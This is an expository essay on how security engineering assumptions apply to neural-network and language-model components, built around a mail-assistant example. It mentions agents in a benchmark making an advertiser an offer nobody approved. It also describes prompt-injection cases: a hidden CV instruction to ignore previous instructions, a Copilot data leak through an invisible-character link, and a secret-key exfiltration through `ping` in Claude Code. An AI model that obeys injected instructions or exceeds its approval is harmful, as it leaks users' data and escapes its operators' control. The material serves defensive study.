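# Security engineering principles for neural-network components: modularity, replaceability and predictability

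## What security engineering assumes about components

Security engineering is the design of systems that must keep working properly while someone tries to make them fail. Much of its method dates from the early 1970s, when people with different access rights began to share one computer. The method divides a system into components, which are parts with their own inputs and outputs, such as a login program or a database. An engineer learns what each component does and uses that knowledge to argue that the whole system is secure. Many systems now contain a different kind of component, a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from code that someone wrote line by line.

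Zhu, Mu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Generative AI Security* that security techniques generally assume systems are "modular and highly predictable", meaning that engineers can easily replace individual components and characterise precisely how each one affects the whole. In their view, generative AI (models that produce text, images or code) breaks these assumptions, so many existing tools are unsuitable for direct use on it.

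Security engineering assumes that components are modular, replaceable and predictable. Components are modular if engineers can understand, change and confine each one separately because they interact only through known interfaces. A component is replaceable if another that meets the same specification can take its place without disturbing the rest of the system. A specification states what a component must and must not do, precisely enough to check the component against it. A component is predictable to the degree that an engineer can know in advance how it will behave on new inputs, including hostile ones.

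### Modules, monitors and principles

The benefits of modularity depend on how a program is divided into modules. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) lists three expected benefits: separate groups can write modules with little need to consult each other, one module can be changed drastically without changing the others, and a reader can study the system one module at a time. Parnas compared two designs for a small program that lists every rotation of every line of a text in alphabetical order. In the first, each processing step was a module and the modules shared a table of the text in memory, so changing how the table packed its characters required changing every module. In the second, a single module held the text and the others fetched characters from it by line, word and position, so the same change affected only that module. Parnas called his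 criterion information hiding, meaning that each module conceals a design decision and its interface reveals as little as possible of its inner workings.

An engineer who can study parts separately can also work out which of them the system's security depends on. Those parts form the trusted computing base (TCB). If they work correctly, the security policy holds, whatever the other parts do. The entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, covers hardware, firmware and software.

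The core of a TCB is the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every requested action against a policy and that no program can bypass. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, recommended it to the US Air Force, which wanted users with different clearances to share a machine. The policy can be a table with users and programs as rows, files and devices as columns, and the permitted operations in the cells. Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, to run on every access, and to be small enough to analyse and test completely. Commercial systems of the day fell far short of the last requirement; the supervisor program of one Honeywell machine had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions. Hiring people to attack the system could not replace analysis, because a failed attack does not show whether the system is secure. The control that CSF Tools' *AC-25*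 page reproduces from NIST's current catalogue repeats Anderson's three requirements almost word for word.

Three years after Anderson, Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, offered designers eight principles. Nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, they wrote, and the principles would at least make flaws fewer and less serious:

- Economy of mechanism: keep the design small and simple, because normal use does not reveal a stray access path and somebody has to find it by inspection.
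- Fail-safe defaults: refuse access unless a rule grants it, so that a mistake tends to show up as a refusal.
- Complete mediation: check every access to every object.
- Open design: depend on secret keys and never on a secret mechanism.
- Separation of privilege: where feasible, require two keys, held apart.
- Least privilege: give each program and user only the permissions the job needs.
- Least common mechanism: minimise the machinery that all users share, since it can leak information between them.
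- Psychological acceptability: make protection so easy to use that people apply it correctly by routine.

They added two ideas from physical security that fit computers less well. The work factor is the cost an attacker must bear to defeat a protection, and compromise recording is a reliable trace that a breach has happened. Saltzer and Schroeder meant the whole list as a set of warnings, not as absolute rules, and practice has followed it unevenly. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that least privilege and separation of privilege had become staples while simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive". A fair comparison therefore sets neural networks against classical systems as engineers really build them, and few of those are models of simplicity. (Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine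 Learning*, has gone through the principles one by one for machine learning.)

### The assumptions at work in a password checker

Saltzer and Schroeder described a password checker that shows why the three assumptions are useful. The system stores only a transformed version of each password, which is very hard to reverse. When a user types a password, the checker transforms it and lets the user in if the result matches the stored value.

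The rest of the system passes the checker a name and a password and gets back a yes or a no. A reviewer can therefore read the checker's code without reading the mail program's, and an engineer who no longer trusts the way it transforms passwords can substitute a stronger method. Users may have to reset their passwords, but no other program needs rewriting.

Predictability contributes most to the security argument. The specification fits in one sentence and determines the outcome even for passwords nobody has ever typed, so one wrong letter leads to the same refusal as a string of nonsense. An engineer can therefore calculate how long guessing would take. There are 26⁴, or 456,976, possible four-letter passwords, which may be enough against somebody typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million a second exhausts them in under half a second. Saltzer and Schroeder warned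 that such calculations have limits, because an attacker may look for a programming error instead of guessing, and nobody can estimate well how long that search will take. But a programming error is at some line of the code, where a reviewer can find it and a programmer can correct it.

### What is different about a neural network

A neural network computes its output from its input using a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the outputs on example data come close to the desired ones. The resulting network has no line of code that states a rule such as "refuse if the values differ". In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) observed that a computation learned this way can be difficult to interpret. They searched image-recognition networks for single units that represented recognisable features,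 and found that random combinations of units looked just as meaningful. So although the network as a whole has a tidy interface, its individual units do not behave like Parnas's modules.

Their other finding concerned predictability, and it gave the field the term adversarial example: an input that somebody has altered slightly, and on purpose, so that the model gets it wrong. Take an image x that the network f classifies correctly, and choose a wrong label l. The attacker looks for the smallest change r that produces that label while every pixel stays in its valid range:

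minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

where m is the number of pixel values. The exact problem is hard, but an approximate search succeeded for every network and every sample that Szegedy and colleagues tried, with changes that people could hardly see. Random noise does far less damage. On handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the images barely readable and the classifier was still right 51 per cent of the time, while deliberate changes of about 0.06 brought accuracy to zero. An engineer who had tested only with noise would have formed quite the wrong idea of this component.

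Replacing the network does not reliably remove the fault either. Szegedy and colleagues built examples against one small digit classifier and fed them to another with larger layers, which misclassified 6.6 per cent of them. When they used examples built against the larger network, the smaller one misclassified 20.3 per cent. Stronger random noise caused no errors in either. Some examples also worked against networks trained on none of the same images. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes this to the largely linear way in which networks respond to their inputs. Many tiny changes that push in the same direction add up to a large one, and networks with different designs share this weakness. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes the standard case, in which a network correctly labels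 a picture of a panda but labels a second picture, identical to the human eye, as something else. Engineers call this brittleness, meaning that a model's output tends to change sharply with a small or irrelevant change of input.

Language models add another difficulty because they have no internal distinction between data and instructions, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces text by repeatedly predicting the next one. A developer's instructions, a user's question and a fetched web page all enter as one stream of tokens, and David C writes that there is "only ever 'next token'". Developers can mark which text is instructions and which is data, and training can teach a model to treat them differently, but nothing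 enforces this learned behaviour.

Two kinds of attack exploit language models' openness to persuasion. A jailbreak is an input, usually from the model's own user, written to make the model produce something it was trained to refuse. Prompt injection places instructions in material the model reads, so that it follows the attacker instead of its user or developer. The attacker needs no access to the system. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the applicant for interview.

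### The familiar tools

Zhu and colleagues argued that the standard tools of computer security each fall short for language-model assistants. Several of these tools depend on a boundary that someone must define in advance. Access control limits what a user or program may reach, but people give assistants such varied tasks that it is hard to list beforehand the data and tools each will need. Sandboxing runs a program in isolation, but an assistant that browses the web and has live connections to other services cannot be fully isolated. Parameterised queries protect databases by fixing the command first and letting the user supply only data. They need a clean division between code and data, which is missing from a prompt that teaches the model its task through examples. Fixed templates would also give up the flexibility that people want from a language model. Encryption hides sensitive data,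 but it is hard to say which data are sensitive, and a model may infer a hidden item from harmless-looking ones around it.

The variety of language makes prompts hard to filter. Rule-based blocking stops text that matches set criteria, but prompts are so complex that it will miss disguised attacks and block innocent text. Blacklists of known attacks, like those in antivirus software, do no better because an attacker can always rephrase an attack. Many jailbreaks still work after translation into another language.

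Software patching is the tool most closely tied to modularity. A programmer can often repair an ordinary program by changing a few lines, but a model's knowledge and abilities may be entangled in the same weights, so fixing one behaviour is liable to disturb others. Relying on the vendors who train the models is not enough either, because they cannot foresee each application's security requirements. Zhu and colleagues expected attacks to look more like social engineering, the manipulation of people, than like technical exploits. They wanted defences with machine learning at their core, including an "AI firewall" that monitors a model's inputs and outputs.

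The paper supports this February 2024 judgement with argument and a few examples, not measurements. The judgement can be tested, and in places it looks too strong. Zhu and colleagues thought it would typically be "difficult or impossible" to limit what a language model can access or do, yet their interim advice was to impose such a limit by keeping models from taking sensitive actions such as spending money.

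Classical security never required every component to be predictable. Anderson designed the reference monitor for a machine on which a malicious user might run any program, and only the monitor and the rest of the trusted computing base had to be small and well understood. A neural network could take the place of that arbitrary program. In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), researchers from Google, the University of California San Diego and five other organisations propose treating the model this way, as untrusted, and enforcing security outside it. They support this with eleven real attacks on agents (models that act through tools), including a data leak through Microsoft Copilot. In every case, they found, the system had allowed an information flow that a sound policy would have blocked.

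They also concede part of the 2024 paper's argument. A phone app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. An agent is given its job in ordinary language and may discover more of what the job involves as it works, and a person or system must turn that job into a policy precise enough to enforce. The two papers agree more than their conclusions suggest, because in both the hard part is specifying what the model should be allowed to do.

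### A mail assistant

A company might give its staff a mail assistant built on a language model. The model reads the developer's standing instructions, the employee's requests, incoming mail and any internal documents it retrieves with a search tool. It has another tool for sending replies. A model's action boundary is the set of interfaces through which it can read or affect protected resources, which in this case are the mailbox, the document search and the outgoing mail. The company writes the standing instructions and can vet its staff, but anyone who knows the mailbox's address can send mail to it.

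An attacker might want confidential documents, or a reply in the company's name that confirms a false change of bank details. To get a document, he sends an ordinary request for a price list and hides in it a line telling the assistant to find another customer's contract and paste the terms into its answer. The model reads the message, searches and replies. It has permission for each of these steps, and no password or programming error comes into it. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, as *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026)

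 puts it in its title, and the mail assistant shows why the question of governance arises. It combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a channel to the outside, a combination known as the "lethal trifecta", and an agent with all three can cause harm while following its task.

David C passes on a simple rule for such cases, which is that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A model that handles mail from strangers would then have no access to privileged tools. This company would have to switch off the document search whenever a stranger's message is in the prompt, but answering strangers from its documents is a large part of why it wanted the assistant.

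## Specifying what the model may do

Before the company can restrict its mail assistant, someone has to write down what the assistant may and must not do. One sentence was enough for the password checker. A trained model comes with three things that resemble a specification: its training examples, the objective (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) and a score on test examples kept out of training. Even together, they leave much of the model's behaviour unspecified.

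### Equal scores, different models

Training searches a large family of possible models for one whose average error is low:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P

Here f is a candidate model, X an input, Y the right answer, ℓ a penalty for a wrong answer, and P the population that the training examples come from. Developers then estimate R on fresh examples from the same P. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same low R. Which model it returns then depends on arbitrary details such as the random seed, a number that fixes the chance events in training. The choice hardly affects the average score on inputs from P, but the models may behave quite differently on other inputs.

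D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, changing only the random seed. The copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points, and 19.7 per cent on heavily pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones. Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease, again differing only by chance, varied more on pictures from a type of camera not in the training data than on the standard test. One hundred language models that worked out whom a pronoun referred to all scored between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent, but the correlation between a model's tendency to favour one gender for an occupation and the actual share of women in that occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

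Some failures in use have a more familiar cause: a misleading training set. One skin-lesion classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious lesions, and any model that scores well on such pictures will tend to have the same defect. Underspecification is harder for a reviewer to deal with because retraining on the same data can produce a different defect. It also weakens replaceability, because two models with equal scores may not meet the same specification. The models in these experiments are small by current standards, but the effect persisted in a larger image model first trained on 300 million pictures, and the reasoning does not depend on size. A good test score is evidence only about what the test measures, so developers have to state and test any other requirement separately.

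### The prompt as a specification

A company that buys a language model usually states its requirements in a prompt. *Specifications* (2024) distinguishes a statement specification, which describes what a task should accomplish, from a solution specification, which provides what is needed to check the result. A prompt is at best a statement specification and is usually incomplete.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how well language models meet requirements that developers leave out of the prompt. They took three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions) and collected 20 plausible requirements for each from published prompts, brainstorming and the mistakes of smaller models. Each prompt stated ten of the 20, rotated so that every requirement was included as often as it was omitted. Short programs or a second language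 model checked the outputs, and a human reviewer agreed with the model's verdicts 95.6 per cent of the time.

The models met an unwritten requirement with at least 98 per cent accuracy in 41.1 per cent of cases. They did best on format, such as opening with a summary (70.7 per cent), and worst on conditional requirements, such as a warning about the weather (22.9 per cent). That is discouraging for security, where most requirements are conditional. For example, the assistant may quote a contract to one customer but must withhold it from another.

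Updating a model can also remove behaviour that the prompt never asked for. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of two model families, GPT-4o and Llama 3. When the prompt left out a requirement, accuracy on that requirement fell by more than 20 per cent in 5.9 per cent of cases, almost twice the rate for requirements stated in the prompt. Even the update from the May to the August 2024 version of GPT-4o made the model 48 per cent less likely to produce skimmable text. A developer who relied on that behaviour would have had no requirement in the prompt to check.

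Stating every requirement in the prompt works only up to a point. The models met a requirement 98.7 per cent of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0 per cent for GPT-4o and 79.7 per cent for Llama 3.3. Some requirements conflicted, for instance when an explanation had to suit beginners and also describe error handling, but the models also met others less often without any evident conflict. Yang and colleagues got better results from a program that searched for the best subset of requirements to state and left out those the model met anyway. This is sensible for a product description, but leaving out a prohibition means relying on default behaviour that the next update may remove.

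These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones probably follow long prompts better. The requirements also concerned quality, and nobody was trying to make the models break them. An average of 85 per cent, or even 99, measures compliance in ordinary use, but an attacker can keep rewording a message until the model breaks a requirement.

Developers must also discover the requirements in the first place, often by reading outputs until something looks wrong. Yang and colleagues estimate how many they would need to read:

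N = log(1 − s) / log(1 − r·v·d)

Here s is the desired chance of finding the requirement, r the share of inputs to which it applies, v the rate at which the model violates it, and d the chance that the reader notices a violation. If a requirement applies to a fifth of inputs, the model violates it half the time and the reader always notices, 29 examples give a 95 per cent chance of finding it. If one incoming email in a thousand contains a hidden instruction, the assistant follows half of them and an employee notices half of those cases, the same 95 per cent chance requires about 12,000 emails, assuming that attacks arrive at random.

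### From sentences to rules

An alternative is to take the decision away from the model. People state the policy in ordinary language, someone translates it into formal rules, and a program outside the model applies those rules to each action. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives a criterion for a correct translation, called mutual entailment. Let N be the natural-language policy and P the formal one. For every state s that the system can reach and every action a:

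P permits a in s if and only if N permits a in s

Nobody can check this directly. Whether N permits an action depends on how one reads N, and natural language is ambiguous at every level. A program that compares the two policies must itself interpret N, so its verdict is only probable. The paper therefore divides the task into three open problems:

- Grounding: engineers must fix what the words refer to, including which actions exist, which documents count as sensitive and which sites count as trusted.
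- Checkability: researchers need to find out whether restricted forms of N and P, such as a template for the prose, would make the comparison reliable enough to support a useful guarantee.
- Synthesis: a translator should come with a bound on how far P can diverge from N, and should be able to revise P as the agent's task changes.

A rule close to the mail assistant's needs shows what grounding involves. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, take a policy against sending outsiders a message that untrusted input has influenced and that carries sensitive data. In Datalog, a language for logical rules over a database, it becomes a single line:

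Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a)

The system blocks action a if all three conditions on the right hold. Further rules pass the labels along, so a message is tainted if it depends on anything tainted. The logic is exact, but somebody has to compile the lists of sensitive files and untrusted sources it uses. Palumbo and colleagues allow a language model to translate the prose policy into rules, and they say this step carries no guarantee. They check that every requirement in the prose has a rule (coverage) and that every rule has a basis in the prose (faithfulness). If the policy omits a condition, runtime enforcement cannot recover it.

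Models are much better at writing valid rules than at writing the intended ones. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a benchmark in which models turn descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. The syntax was valid in 96.1 per cent of cases, but GPT-4o captured the intended problem in only 24.8 per cent and the best specially trained model in 34.2 per cent. Newer models may well do better. The gap is still dangerous because a valid rule with the wrong meaning will run without triggering the syntax error that would stop the policy from loading.

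*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) adds a second model to check the translation. The first model drafts rules in Cedar, Amazon's authorisation language, ordinary software looks for syntax errors and contradictions, and the second model judges whether the rules match the prose. Mondl and colleagues applied this to an 88-rule policy for an agent that handles medical records. Earlier researchers had written checks by hand for 23 of the rules. When Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs against the new policy, it blocked 42 of 49 adversarial runs that had been recorded with the handwritten checks in place. In the other seven, the agent never tried to change a record.

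On ordinary tasks, however, the same policy blocked 85 of the 86 runs that tried to change a record. Many of those runs did violate the written policy, which told the agent to restate the patient's identity and ask for confirmation first. But Mondl and colleagues measured how much of the written policy their rules covered, not how much useful work the agent could still do, so their figures don't show whether the policy was properly strict or unworkable. They warn that developers tend to switch protection off when restrictions are excessive.

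Someone who knows what the company meant by its written policy has to read the formal version compiled from it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes the present choice as one between unreliable natural-language policies and formal languages that people find unusable. It favours translating prose into a formal policy, provided that whoever wrote the prose can check the result.

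### Specifying outcomes

Rules of this kind govern actions, but people usually care about consequences, and the same reply can be harmless to one reader and seriously harm another. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes specifying consequences directly, using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

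*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* grades each component of its framework by how much safety it would provide if it worked. Specifications range from level 0, meaning no specification, to level 7, a complete account of everything humans might want in every context. A natural-language specification interpreted by a black-box AI, such as a prompt, is level 2. Handwritten formal rules for limited properties are level 3.

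The guarantee can be no better than the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a simple case in which the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A system proved safe over n steps is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001 and n is 1,000, the guaranteed probability is only about 37 per cent. Dalrymple and colleagues answer critics who think the world is too complex to model by arguing that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

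Dalrymple and colleagues themselves raise a harder objection about the specification. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about borderline cases. One could forbid only advice that the system "believes" to be harmful, but verifying this requires a reliable way to read beliefs out of the model. A measurable proxy for harm may track it well in normal conditions but stop doing so once a capable system optimises for the proxy, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

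They answer that a specification for a whole system can be easier to write than one for its parts. Engineers can formally define a collision, for example, even though nobody can formally define correct recognition of a pedestrian. They also list narrower targets, such as ensuring that nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials. This answer seems right for those cases, but it doesn't show how to specify harmful advice. They expect AI to improve automated proof, which would strengthen the verifier but not settle what it should prove.

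By 2026 the ambitious version was not yet standard engineering practice. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) still presents formally verifiable learned world models as a vision, though it points to early results, including models whose error can be measured. Working systems such as those of Palumbo and Mondl guarantee only that an agent's actions obey a given set of rules.

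### A specification for the mail assistant

The company can start from what it has to lose: the contents of the mailbox, the internal documents, and its word, since a customer may act on whatever a reply confirms. Next to each of the assistant's actions (reading mail, searching documents and sending replies) it writes prohibitions in terms that a program can check, such as addresses, labels and counts. The remaining requirements concern what the text says, and for these it can only measure how often the assistant complies. Each such requirement needs a set of test mails, a way of scoring them and an acceptable failure rate, for example no more than one wrong price in 500 answers. (Deciding which mails count as valid tests is a difficulty of its own, and it returns when a flaw needs repair.)

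| Requirement | How the company checks it | Where it applies the check |
|---|---|---|
| Reply only to the address that wrote in | A program compares two addresses | Mail-sending tool |
| With an outsider's mail in the prompt, open only documents marked "releasable" | A program reads the label | Document search |
| Get an employee's approval for any reply with an account number | A program looks for the digits, and misses a number spelled out in words | Mail-sending tool |
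| State prices correctly | Staff measure the error rate | Tests before release, then regular samples |
| Never confirm a change of bank details | Staff measure the failure rate on hostile test mails | Tests before release, then a filter on outgoing mail |

The last requirement is too important to depend on a model that sometimes fails. The company can add a rule outside the assistant requiring the finance department to call a known number before accepting new bank details. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) supports enforcing requirements outside the model in this way. It reports that most agent benchmarks contain no security or safety requirements precise enough to verify, but that simple program checks can enforce many of the requirements that are. Others still need a model's judgement.

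The table also contains a mistake. Some months later, a stranger tries the price-list trick to get another customer's contract. The contract is labelled "releasable" because an employee once had to send it to the customer who signed it. The reply goes to the address the request came from, so every check passes and the log records no violation. The company meant "releasable to this recipient", but its rule tests only the document, Releasable(d), instead of the document and the recipient together, Releasable(d, r). An employee reviewing the rule could easily have approved it, since the word "releasable" does not show that the recipient is missing.

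Real incidents have exposed similar gaps. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a Microsoft Copilot leak in which an attacker sent an email containing a hidden prompt. When the user asked for a summary, Copilot searched for private information, encoded it in invisible characters and put it into a link, which sent out the data when the user clicked it. A policy that covered only sending email would have missed this, because Copilot sent none. The paper also describes a case involving the programming agent Claude Code, which asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown domains. Its developers had exempted `ping`, which tests whether another computer is reachable. `ping` first looks up the computer's name, so a hidden instruction in a code file could make the agent leak a secret key by putting it in that name.

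## Testing how predictable the model is

For prices and changes of bank details, the company has to measure how often the assistant fails. A model can be unpredictable in four different ways, and each calls for its own test:

- Variation between identical runs: the assistant answers the same mail differently on two occasions. Testers send one input many times and compare the results.
- Sensitivity to irrelevant changes: a customer rephrases a question and gets a different price. Testers reword inputs without changing the right answer and see whether accuracy drops.
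- Rare failures: the assistant misquotes a price once in several thousand mails. Testers draw a large random sample of realistic mail and count the errors.
- Failures that an attacker searches for: a stranger rewrites a mail until the assistant confirms his account number. Testers play the stranger and record how many attempts they need.

### Why identical runs differ

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software that runs it normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same text. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from Thinking Machines Lab, shows that it often does not. The lab asked an open model about the physicist Richard Feynman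 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

Rounding can make a model answer the same prompt differently, even when it always picks the most probable token. Computers store fractional numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers, so other people's requests can alter the last digits of a calculation. If two tokens are almost equally probable, that is enough to change which one ranks first, and the rest of the text continues from a different word. *Understanding and Mitigating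 Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the processors also matter, and that in models that reason at length, a small early difference can grow into a different chain of thought.

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the operations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers then matched. The new operations were slower, and one test workload took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for serving models, built on this work.

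Reproducible output helps security work because an investigator can replay a recorded incident and see the same behaviour. It does not remove brittleness, however, because a deterministic model's fixed answer to an exact prompt may still be wrong, and an extra comma may change it. The image classifiers that Szegedy and colleagues fooled used no random sampling. Determinism can also help an attacker, since an email that works once against a given prompt will work again.

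### Right once and right every time

Most companies leave random sampling on, so a single try can make a model look much better than it is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change names, order or layout but keep the task. At least three out of four people had solved each original without tools. Every model answered every question six times.

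The usual score is the share of single answers that are correct. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would be right every time. If c of the six answers to a question are correct, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. A model with one wrong answer in six scores 83 per cent on a single try but only 5/15, or 33 per cent, on this measure. Multiplying the values for the four questions in a family gives the chance of 16 correct answers out of 16.

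The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent of single tries right and averaged 85.8 per cent on the family measure. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led on the family measure with 92.4 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind it on single tries and 29.4 points behind on families. Averaged over the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, which deterministic serving would not fix, and the other half came from questions it got wrong only sometimes. In one spatial-reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. Models got that variant wrong in 78 of 108 runs, and gave 11 wrong answers to the other three questions combined.

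Errors of visual perception caused 73 per cent of wrong answers. The mail assistant reads mostly text, and on text-only families the nine best models scored between 83 and 97 per cent. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had answered wrongly while they were writing the test, so the scores do not estimate the error rate on ordinary mail. The gap between the two measures is still a reason for caution when only a single-try score is available.

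Agents have more opportunities to go wrong because one task can take many steps. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task from two benchmarks, one of general assistance and one of simulated customer service. They score an agent's consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the proportion of runs in which it succeeds. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. They also reworded the instructions and made tools fail at random. Most agents handled the tool failures well, but many did worse with reworded instructions. Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only a little, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

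Newer agents are far more capable, but their results still vary between runs. *CoworkerBench* (2026) tests agents on everyday office work. The best one, running Astra 6.2, solved 68.2 per cent of tasks on a single run. On the 94 tasks with three scored runs, it solved 84 per cent at least once and 50 per cent every time. If it had the same 68.2 per cent chance on each task, it would solve only about 32 per cent every time, so it must be reliable on some tasks and inconsistent on others. It solved 32 tasks on some runs but not on others. In 16 of these, the agent did something on a failing run that the task required it not to do. In one case, agents made an advertiser an offer that nobody had approved. Such failures should worry a security reviewer more than a missing answer.

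The gap between solving a task once and solving it every time widens with more repetitions. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 507 business tasks 20 times each. The open model Kimi-K3 solved 93.9 per cent of them at least once but only 17.6 per cent all 20 times. Claude Opus 5 had the highest share solved all 20 times, 47.5 per cent. GPT-6 Astra ranked second on that measure but fifth on single runs, so a company that chooses its model by single-run scores may pass over a more dependable one. Averages can also hide variation between runs. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), average scores hardly changed when agents repeated their tasks, because gains on some tasks cancelled losses on others. Yet only 12 of the 24 tasks that passed at least once passed on every repeat.

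### Rare failures

Suppose staff draw 3,000 mails at random from the kind the assistant will receive, and it handles all of them correctly. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The largest p that leaves this chance at 5 per cent or more is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

The test therefore gives an upper bound of about 0.1 per cent on the failure rate, with 95 per cent confidence. Dividing three by the number of clean tests gives approximately this bound. To show that the model meets the company's limit of one wrong price in 500 answers, staff would need about 1,500 answers with no errors, or about 2,400 if there is one error. At 2,000 mails a day, a failure rate of 0.1 per cent would still mean two failures a day. To show that the rate is below one in a million, staff would need three million clean tests.

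Few companies can afford that, and small tests do miss harmful answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them.

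They found a cheaper way to estimate such small probabilities. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, which gives harmful answers much more often, and then correct for the alteration:

estimated risk = (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here x₁ to xₖ are answers from the unsafe version, h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and p and q are the probabilities of that answer under the real and the unsafe version. A harmful answer that is a thousand times as likely under the unsafe version as under the real one counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, Angell and colleagues could estimate a risk of about one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model over the internet seldom has. Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewording could change the risk of a request by several orders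 of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the risk of another.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small set of test prompts to forecast the risk of unwanted behaviour in a larger set. They estimate the probability p that each test prompt produces the behaviour and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). The highest score tends to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so they fit a line to the ten highest test scores and extend it. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk among 90,000, their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. The company could use such a forecast to judge whether a flaw that never showed up in a trial is likely to appear in a year of use. But the method assumes that the prompts in use come from the same source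 as those in the test, and that attackers do not adapt.

### Attackers choose their inputs

A failure rate of 0.1 per cent is much less reassurance against somebody who can keep trying. If every attempt has that chance and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, apply the same reasoning to a reference monitor that correctly refuses access 99 per cent of the time, and note that an attacker can exploit the remaining 1 per cent. By the formula above, an attacker who made 300 attempts would have about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

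The independence assumption can hold quite well for a weak model. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested a small open model on which the most effective kind of attack worked about half the time. The estimated chance of success was 86.1 per cent after three attempts and 99.6 per cent after ten, close to what independence predicts. If the attacker sent the same prompt every time, the estimate after ten attempts fell to 93.6 per cent.

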